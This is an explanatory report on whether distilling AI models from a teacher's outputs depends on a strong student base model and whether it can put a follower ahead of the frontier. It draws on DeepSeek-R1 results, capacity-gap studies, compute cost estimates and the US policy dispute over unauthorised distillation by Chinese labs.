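# Whether distillation needs a strong student model, and whether it can overtake the AI frontier

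## The claim and the terms it depends on

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends prompts to a capable model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains a second model (the student) to produce similar ones. Most distillation is routine. AI companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distil other people's models for research. It became a political issue when American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission, and people in Washington began to ask how much a competitor can gain that way.

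A common view is that distillation helps a developer who already has a capable model and a lot of computing power. It keeps that developer close behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time, but never puts it in front. The clearest statement of this view is *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. It considers how a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power might compete with them. The company could invent better methods faster than they do, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI thinks only faster invention gives the company a chance of taking the lead, while the other two mainly help it catch up. It adds that a company that has caught up finds it easier to overtake its rivals afterwards, a qualification people easily leave out when they repeat the claim.

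### How developers make a language model, and where a teacher fits in

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. It picks up facts and patterns of language along the way, and the result is called a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, mainly by two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate high-quality example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems itself, and attempts that pass a check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, earn a reward and become more likely.

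The phases build on each other. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a model can solve more RL problems after SFT, so it learns from harder ones, and that a stronger base model makes more advanced post-training possible.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a useful example because it went through all these stages and then became a teacher. DeepSeek first tried RL directly on a base model, without any example answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the resulting model checked and reconsidered its own work, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore added a starter set of examples, known as cold-start data, along with SFT and further filtering. It then used about 800,000 samples curated with R1 to fine-tune existing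 open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, at sizes from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For comparison, it also ran large-scale RL directly on a model with 32 billion parameters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the student of the same size scored 72.6% in single attempts on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while the model trained directly with RL scored 47.0%.

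That gap explains why developers want teachers. But DeepSeek did not have to pre-train the students. Alibaba and Meta had already done it.

Specialists disagree about which stages of training a teacher model contributes to. CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants stronger countermeasures, lists four uses: generating training text, supplying step-by-step reasoning to imitate, cleaning datasets, and grading the student's attempts during RL. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that grading matters much, because it is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use that way. He places the main contribution in SFT and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and SFT, where the student picks up habits from the teacher's worked reasoning that RL later strengthens. Beren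 (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that teacher outputs mostly give RL a starting point and that the large gains come from RL itself, which runs on the student's own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because the student has to learn from the reward which of its own moves work.

All three have a stake in the question. CNAS is arguing for a crackdown, and Lambert and Beren both train models with the technique. Even so, they largely agree that a teacher's outputs can replace a good part of the training data and perhaps some of the grading, but not the pre-training run or the student's training on its own attempts.

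### What counts as distillation

The word has an older technical meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of large, cumbersome networks at a lower running cost, so they trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible answer. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each possible answer $i$, and turns the scores into probabilities by

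$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution, so that the student can learn from answers the teacher considers very unlikely. Those answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a much better chance than of passing for a carrot, and a student that learns the ratio learns something about how its teacher generalises.

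On a test of handwritten digits, the big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the big one's probabilities cut its errors to 74. Another student never saw a 3 during training, but it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers adjusted a single value.

In 2015, distillation meant training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities, typically to make a large model cheaper to run. This is logit distillation, and in a language model the probabilities are those of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Today the term more often refers to output distillation, which means prompting a model, sometimes a competitor's, and training on the text it returns.

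Companies sell access to their models through an interface that does not expose the probabilities needed for matching, as Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so an outsider generally has to train on the model's text. That can be enough. Epoch AI says DeepSeek's students were trained by matching probabilities, but Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classes them as plain fine-tuning on R1's text, which is consistent with the 800,000 samples used to train them. So the 72.6% score did not require access to the teacher's probabilities. It did draw on R1's written-out reasoning, which many American companies now hide from their users.

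A company that distils its own models works under much easier conditions. It can read all of the teacher's output probabilities, run the teacher as often as it can afford, and do so without anyone's permission. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models in this way. The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek built its V4 model by training a separate expert for each domain, then having a single student write its own attempts while the experts gave feedback on every token. The success of these methods doesn't show that distillation would work as well for a competitor who sees only text and whom the teacher's owner is trying to keep out.

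Weight theft, unlike distillation, means copying the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that this file is probably several terabytes for today's leading models. Whoever has the file has the model's capabilities without needing the team, the months of research or the money spent on training. Distillation, she said, lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building its own model, but it cannot take an existing model wholesale.

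In this report, "theft" means stealing a model's weights, but others in the debate also use the word for learning from a model's outputs. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee approved in April 2026, targets extraction through outputs. LawAI, a legal research institute, likewise takes "model theft" in this context to mean learning enough from a model's outputs to approximate its behaviour.

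### The argument

With the terms fixed, the claim comes apart into four premises and two conclusions.

1. A student gains from a teacher only as far as its own base model allows.
2. Making such a student takes compute (computing power for training, testing and running models) and engineering that distillation does not supply.
3. Training on a teacher's outputs does not carry a student past the teacher.
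4. By the time the copy is ready, the frontier has moved.

**Conclusion A.** Distillation yields fast following, not leadership.

**Conclusion B.** How much a rival would gain by stealing weights depends on how far distillation already takes it.

Distillation depends on a strong base model, which is expensive to make, and this limits who can benefit from it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that regards unauthorised distillation as a growing danger, accepts part of this argument. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the student's abilities depend partly on the compute available to train it.

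The teacher's ability and the time needed to train a copy limit how far imitation can go. If imitation can at best match the teacher, the leaders still gain ground while the copy is being trained. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative delay in its discussion of copied methods. The teacher may also not be the best model, because companies can reserve their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. A perfect copy of the best public model may therefore be behind on the day it is finished.

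Still, the premises don't show that followers can never lead, because they concern a training method rather than the companies that use it. A company can distil to catch up and then pull ahead through its own RL or inventions, a possibility Epoch AI left open. Lambert compares the idea that distillation bars Chinese models from the lead to the idea that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, could never beat the larger Opus. Sonnet did beat Opus at one point, and Lambert attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus. He still thinks Chinese models are unlikely to take the lead. Conclusion A is therefore most defensible as a claim about what distillation contributes, since forecasting who will lead requires further premises about compute and research.

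In Conclusion B, the added value of theft is what stolen weights give a rival beyond what it could get anyway, including through distillation. Theft adds a lot if distillation leaves the rival a year behind the frontier, but if distillation already brings it within weeks, theft adds little except the difference between a distilled copy and the weights themselves.

### How the question reached the White House

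Distillation came to public notice in January 2025, shortly after R1's release, when OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its models' outputs improperly. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use those outputs to develop competing models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" but did not go into detail, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Anthropic made a more specific complaint, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax and counted about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

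On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which its director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He accepted distillation itself as a valid part of the AI ecosystem, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*. China's Foreign Ministry called the charges groundless.

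Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes the memorandum's comparison of distilled models with their originals. Kratsios wrote that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but let their makers spend far less to release products that seem to match it "on select benchmarks".

Whether he is right matters for more than intellectual property. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) pointed out in November that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China, because developers there can draw on capabilities that American companies have already paid to create. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular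 lab.

### What it would mean to surpass

Noah Lebovic, who tests AI models on security work, disputed Kratsios's sentence the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026). His example was GLM 5.1, a model from China's Zhipu AI that was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 on a private evaluation of ten scenarios in which a model must find and exploit a real weakness in a computer system. The weaknesses were not public, so GLM 5.1's better result is unlikely to come from tuning to a known test. Lebovic granted that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both newer American models, outperformed GLM 5.1.

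He and Kratsios can both be right, because "surpass" has at least three senses: beating another model on one benchmark, in one domain, or across most capabilities. Beating a strong model on one benchmark is fairly easy, especially for a developer who picks which benchmarks to publish. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published for its Kimi K3 model, which beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But British and American government institutes that tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities rated it significantly below other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Lebovic's result is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but it covers only one domain. A model can beat the original at hacking and still fall short of the "full performance" Kratsios wrote about.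 Overtaking the frontier requires a lead across most capabilities.

Passing a teacher is also different from overtaking a rival company. When Sonnet beat Opus, a student passed its teacher, but Anthropic owned both models, so no company overtook another. Kimi K3's wins over Fable 5 were against a rival's model, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have taught Kimi K3. If so, those wins aren't evidence about whether students can pass their teachers. GLM 5.1 passed its alleged teacher in one domain, but the teacher's maker already had a better model by then.

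Even that case doesn't test how far imitation alone can take a model. According to Hugging Face, Zhipu trains its GLM-5 models with several rounds of RL, so GLM 5.1's edge over Opus 4.6 may come from that training rather than from imitation.

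## How strong the student must already be

Premise 1 is that a student gains from a teacher only as far as its own base model allows. Early evidence for it comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which tested reports from several teams that open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations nearly matched ChatGPT. The makers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online.

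In blind comparisons, crowd workers judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the copies did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, their best copy opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, just as ChatGPT did. Its explanation was completely wrong, but a crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss that.

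Using a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations did not. Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT's knowledge comes from pre-training, and that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller than a pre-training corpus cannot supply the knowledge a weaker base model lacks. They advised open developers to build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Even in 2023, however, imitation could teach a narrow skill. When they trained LLaMA on about 6,000 questions and answers generated in the style of a single factual test, it came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

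### What worked reasoning changed

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave conclusions. A reasoning model such as R1 first writes out its working, including checks, dead ends and corrections, so a student trained on that text can imitate how the model solves problems as well as its answers. Developers can also discard working that ends in a wrong answer, at least in subjects like mathematics where a program can check the answer. Base models had also improved by 2025, so the written-out reasoning was not the only reason for the results that followed.

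DeepSeek's six students allow the best comparison across sizes, because DeepSeek trained them all on the same 800,000 samples without any RL. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists their scores after training but not before. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports new tests of the two smallest students and their base models. The table combines results from both papers. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. Every figure is the percentage of problems solved in single attempts.

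| Student's base model | AIME 2024, before → after (retest) | AIME 2024 (DeepSeek) | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 → 28.7 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 52.3 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | – | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | – | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
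| R1 itself (the teacher) | – | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Both retested students more than doubled their scores after the same training, but the smaller one gained 17 points and the larger one gained 32. The starting scores are rough because they depend heavily on how the tester prompts a base model, which hasn't been trained to answer questions. The gain is also large in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which reports 1.9% for the same 7B base model and 46.5% for its distilled version.

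Going from 1.5 billion parameters to 14 billion adds 41 points on AIME, but going from 14 billion to 32 billion adds only 3. This may mean that once a student's base model is good enough, improving it matters little and the teacher's own score of 79.8% becomes the limit. A better base still helps a little, though. *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that training on a larger set of examples distilled from R1 brought the 32B base to 72.7% on AIME, nearly the same as DeepSeek's result, and a 72B base to 76.5%. More data from the same teacher did little and a bigger base did somewhat more, which is a milder version of what Gudibande and colleagues saw.

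Size is also a poor measure of strength. DeepSeek's 70B Llama student did worse on AIME than its 32B Qwen student. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), students built on the newer Qwen3-4B-Base averaged about 44% on five mathematics tests, while those built on the older Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 39%. Arranging the training data in six different ways never moved a student's average by more than 1.5 points. Pre-training quality mattered more than parameter count, and both mattered more than the arrangement of the training data.

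The base model also has to suit the teacher. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) fine-tuned several students on 6,000 samples of reasoning from QwQ, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32B Qwen student roughly matched QwQ in mathematics. Llama students trained on the same samples got worse on every test except GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Samples from R1 worked across a wider range of students, so the problem is specific to some pairings of teacher and student.

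Outside mathematics and code, the gains look much more like those of 2023. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared models before and after distillation from R1 on a broad set of practical tasks. The Qwen models improved by 1.63% overall and the Llama models by 2.65%, and several students got worse at understanding or writing text. Most of the test material was in Chinese, which may have affected the Llama results in particular. Still, a student may double its AIME score without becoming a much better model in general.

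### Compared with learning alone

A developer without a teacher can train the base model directly with RL, so the value of distillation also depends on how well RL would have worked. In DeepSeek's comparison using a 32B base model, the distilled student beat the RL-trained model on AIME and every other test, even though the RL run lasted more than 10,000 steps and produced a model that roughly matched QwQ's preview version.

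Weaker bases did even worse. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried pure RL on a 7B model and a 16B model and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and could not make use of the extra reasoning. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32B parameters or more. Yet a 7B student trained only to imitate R1 scored 55.5% on AIME. Weak students learn less from a teacher (Premise 1), but they may need one more than strong students do, because they are less likely to find good reasoning by themselves. Premise 1 therefore doesn't imply that distillation is worth less to them than the alternatives.

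RL on small models has improved since. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists successes at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, although its 1.5B example started from one of DeepSeek's distilled students. *FIPO* (2026) reports 40.0% on AIME 2024 after RL alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek's distilled student, built on the same base model, scored 55.5%. The advantage of having a teacher also varies between companies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares results from two of them. Averaged over several tests, DeepSeek's distilled model beat its RL-only counterpart by 13 points, but Mistral found a difference of less than 2 points in a similar comparison on a 24B model.

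DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. No experiment in the paper tests this judgement, but DeepSeek's distilled models had just done remarkably well, so the company had no obvious reason to play the method down.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Unlike in the cases so far, a better teacher may not produce a better student when the student is small. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set came from QwQ and contained long reasoning with frequent reflection and reconsideration. The other came from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size as QwQ and was short and direct.

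Students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from the short solutions, and larger students learned more from the long ones. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the 1.5B Qwen student scored 34.2% after short solutions and 27.0% after long ones. The 7B student scored slightly higher after long solutions, and the 32B student scored 73.0% after long solutions and 59.3% after short ones. These figures compare two ways of teaching, so they don't show that long solutions made the small students worse than they were before training.

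Li and colleagues also compared a large teacher, with 72 billion parameters, with a small one of 3 billion, but this evidence is weaker. The smallest students did better with the small teacher, but students with 3 billion parameters already did as well or slightly better with the large one in both model families.

The 3B limit describes one way of training on one modest dataset, and a developer with more data or a better recipe can push it lower. DeepSeek's 1.5B student improved a great deal by learning from R1's long reasoning, with a hundred times as many samples as Li and colleagues used and a base trained specially for mathematics. Li and colleagues found that such a base narrows the gap, and they suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little of the subject to follow the argument. They also found that a 3B student trained on one part long reasoning to four parts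 short averaged 45.9%, better than with either alone.

Mistral had the same problem with its Ministral 3 family of small models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), plain fine-tuning on reasoning made the 3B version brittle and long-winded, and some of its answers never ended. Mistral fixed this by training the student to match a stronger model's output probabilities, which a competitor who sees only that model's text cannot do.

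Researchers refer to the general pattern as the capacity gap: beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. They have known of it for years. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) tried to find a rule that would give the best teacher size for any size of student. The most thorough study since is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, who did most of the work at Apple. They trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, using logit distillation during pre-training, and measured each model's cross-entropy, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Lower is better. They found that the student's error $L_S$ follows

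$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

where $L_T$ is the teacher's error, $N_S$ the number of parameters in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the error that the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, without a teacher. The remaining letters are positive constants, which the researchers fitted to their results.

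The first term of the formula is the teacher's error, and everything after the plus sign is the student's failure to mimic the teacher. When the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, which lowers the first term but raises the two factors in front of the last bracket, because a better teacher is harder to mimic. At first the student still benefits, but eventually the extra difficulty outweighs the teacher's improvement, and the student gets worse as its teacher gets better. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains on more data, so a more capable student can make use of a better teacher.

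The turning point depends on the ratio between $L_T$, the teacher's error in predicting text, and $\tilde{L}_S$, the error the student could have reached alone. Size affects it only through those errors. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the capacity gap as a difference in ability to learn, with a difference in size as one special case. This supports premise 1 rather precisely, since the formula includes how well the student could have done alone.

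However, it has little bearing on a Chinese developer that trains on the text of an American model, because that developer already has a base model and uses the teacher afterwards. *Ministral 3* shows that the stage matters. During pre-training, Mistral's 14B student did better with the 24B Mistral Small 3.1 as its teacher than with the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. During post-training, the students did benefit from the stronger teacher. Mistral trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities in both stages, so the kind of access does not explain the difference. This may be because the student has to mimic its teacher on every kind of text in pre-training, while post-training covers a narrower range of tasks and starts from an already capable student.

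Li and colleagues did find the gap in post-training, but only among student models far smaller than those of companies competing near the frontier. A company with a large, modern base model has little reason to worry that a rival's best model will be too good to learn from.

### Does the teacher add ability or bring it out?

Premise 1 can hold for two reasons. A weak student may be unable to learn what its teacher offers. Or the teacher may offer little that is new, and mostly train the student to use what it learned in pre-training. In the second case, the base model's abilities set a hard limit on what distillation can bring out.

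The usual argument for the second view comes from small datasets. In 2025, two projects, LIMO and s1, each got strong results in mathematics by training a model on about 1,000 worked examples or fewer. Proponents argue that so few examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so it must have already learned the mathematics and needed only to learn to work through problems step by step.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models of several sizes on the small s1 dataset and compared them with DeepSeek's students. At 32 billion parameters, the s1-trained student scored 87.0% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, against 91.4% for DeepSeek's student, and the two were level on GPQA. At 1.5 billion parameters, the s1-trained student scored only 42.6% on MATH, against 81.8% for DeepSeek's. A strong base model needed far fewer examples than a weak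 one, as one would expect if it already had most of the ability.

The AIME results complicate this account. The 32B student trained on the small dataset scored only 36.7% on AIME, against 83.3% for DeepSeek's, so the small dataset was evidently not enough for harder problems. These scores are imprecise, because AIME has only 30 problems. DeepSeek's 1.5B student even beat its 7B student on the same test, which is surely noise. The MATH results have a different limitation. The students trained on the s1 data started from versions that Alibaba had already post-trained, so they already had some of their skill on MATH.

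Part of what the student learns also seems to be a habit. Li and colleagues compared students before and after training and found that the tokens whose ranking shifted most were words such as "wait" and "but". In 2023, picking up a teacher's style was a sign that imitation had failed. In a reasoning model, however, "wait" often comes just before the model rechecks a step, so learning the style partly means learning the method. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) attributes the advantage of distilled students to this kind of flexible reasoning, and suggests that larger base models may already show it to some degree. If so, a teacher gives small models something that large ones can develop through RL alone. DeepSeek's large base model did so, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL without any examples to imitate.

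Even that base model may have been trained on other models' outputs. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use OpenAI's outputs in pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. For a cleaner test, it ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning models and so could not have been trained on their reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, so base models do contain some reasoning ability that did not come from a reasoning teacher.

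The best evidence on the other side comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025). The paper counts how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, a measure known as pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 suggests that a model has an ability but uses it unreliably.

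Yang Yue and colleagues used this measure to conclude that RL keeps a model within the limits of its base. It makes the model more reliable at problems the base could already solve occasionally. But DeepSeek's distilled 7B student stayed clearly ahead of its base however many attempts both had, which suggests it could solve problems the base practically never solved. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new patterns of reasoning from the teacher.

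The way RL works makes this plausible. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A teacher that can solve the problem gives the student a worked solution to learn from. Teachers can often solve many problems that their students can't. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), QwQ-32B solved 76.7% of the AIME 2025 problems within 64 attempts, while two small Qwen models solved 43.3% and 56.7% even with 256 attempts.

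One objection to the claim that RL adds no ability is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses make weak base models look more capable than they are, and so make RL look less useful. They don't explain away the result for distillation, because luck should help the base model at least as much as the distilled student. Another objection is that RL methods keep improving. *FIPO* lists AIME 2024 scores between 22.0% and 40.0% for three methods on the same 7B base. But those are single-attempt scores, which a model can raise just by becoming more reliable.

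The distillation result is also limited because it rests mainly on a single 7B student and a teacher with 671 billion parameters. A small model has much to learn from so large a teacher. A frontier developer's base model may already have most of the abilities it could gain from a rival's outputs, in which case distillation would mainly save the developer time. On the present evidence, distillation adds ability to small students and mostly brings out existing ability in strong ones.

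### Downloading a base model

The need for a strong student matters less if anyone can get one for free. Apart from Apple and Mistral, almost every team in this section took its students from someone else, usually Alibaba or Meta. DeepSeek chose Alibaba's and Meta's models even though it could have used its own. Open-weight models have greatly weakened premise 1 as a barrier to newcomers. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues told open developers to concentrate on better base models, and several large companies have since built them and given them away.

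An open-weight model can also be the teacher. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reportedly used outputs from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Nobody can close the developer's account or hide an open-weight teacher's reasoning from it. Because the developer has the weights, it can also read every output probability and use logit distillation. It can also use the teacher as its base model instead of distilling from it.

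Having a model's weights can also save much of the pre-training. Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by cutting down an existing 24B model and retraining what was left to match the original. This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion. The 14B version came close to the 24B original on most tests. Mistral owned the original, but the same procedure would work on a downloaded model.

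So premise 1 now excludes few developers from distilling usefully, but it still limits how far they get. The best downloadable base model is the best one a company has chosen to release, which may not be the best that exists. A follower that relies on downloads also has to wait for the next release, because the weights don't include the training data or the experience of building the model. And since every competitor can download the same model, it gives the follower little advantage over them.

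The download also doesn't include computing power. Fine-tuning a small student takes little, but the developer of a large one still has to find enough for RL, testing and serving the finished model to customers.

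## What compute and engineering distillation leaves to the follower

Premise 2 is that making a capable student takes compute and engineering that distillation does not supply. A rule of thumb gives an idea of the compute. A training run takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations (FLOP), where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. Running the model on a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

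DeepSeek's 32B student started from a Qwen2.5 base model, and Alibaba gives the size of that series' pre-training data as 18 trillion tokens in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek fine-tuned the student on about 4 billion tokens. The rule gives

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 8 \times 10^{20}$$

for the fine-tuning and

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24}$$

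for the pre-training, about 4,500 times as much. Distillation looks cheap because someone has already paid for the base model.

The ratio of 4,500 is somewhat too high. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all, and each student trained on them two or three times. That lowers the ratio to between 1,400 and 2,100. CNAS uses a larger figure, 6.4 billion tokens, from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Epoch AI had to guess the average length and chose 8,000 tokens, but even the programming samples, the longest kind, average only about 7,400. Even with the larger figure and three passes, pre-training would have taken more than 900 times as much compute as fine-tuning.

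The table's two estimates convert operations into chip-hours by dividing them by the chip's top speed and by the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. They take the top speed, $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, from Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* and assume that the fraction is 30%. Epoch AI calculated the figure for V3, whose base model DeepSeek used to build R1, from DeepSeek's account of the run. The other figures come from DeepSeek.

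| Work | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 32B student | 1,500–2,300 (estimate) | $3,000–5,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| RL for R1-Zero, the version without examples | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Pre-training V3 | 2.66 million | $5.3 million |
| Pre-training the 32B Qwen base model | 3.2 million (estimate) | $6.5 million |

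A cluster of 512 chips, the number DeepSeek used for R1, could fine-tune the student in an afternoon but would take almost nine months to pre-train the student's base model.

People often leave out the base model when they discuss these costs. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* gave R1's training cost as $294,000, which is the sum of the table's second, third and fourth rows. Pre-training the base model, V3, took 18 times as many chip-hours as the work in those three rows combined.

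A developer without its own R1 would also have to buy the samples. At the prices Epoch AI listed in early 2025, 4.3 billion tokens of output cost about $9,500 from R1 and about $260,000 from OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is close to what DeepSeek spent on R1's own training. So premise 2 applies to a company that wants to compete near the frontier and needs a much larger base model and its own RL. It hardly applies to someone who wants a small model that is good at mathematics, since a free download and a few thousand dollars are enough.

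### How much compute a teacher saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is about how far a company can get with less compute than its rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. A method narrows that gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent better methods faster than richer ones. Having less compute pushes them to try risky ideas that save it, and DeepSeek has had several good ones. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Some inventions also save more compute in larger training runs. Richer companies can also pay for better researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Scaling laws, reasoning models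 and modern language models all came from Google or OpenAI.

Copying other companies' methods has a better record. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to its performance with little information about how it worked. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute. But rich companies can also copy poor ones, especially when the poor ones publish their models. And MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently haven't learned everything they need to know from copying.

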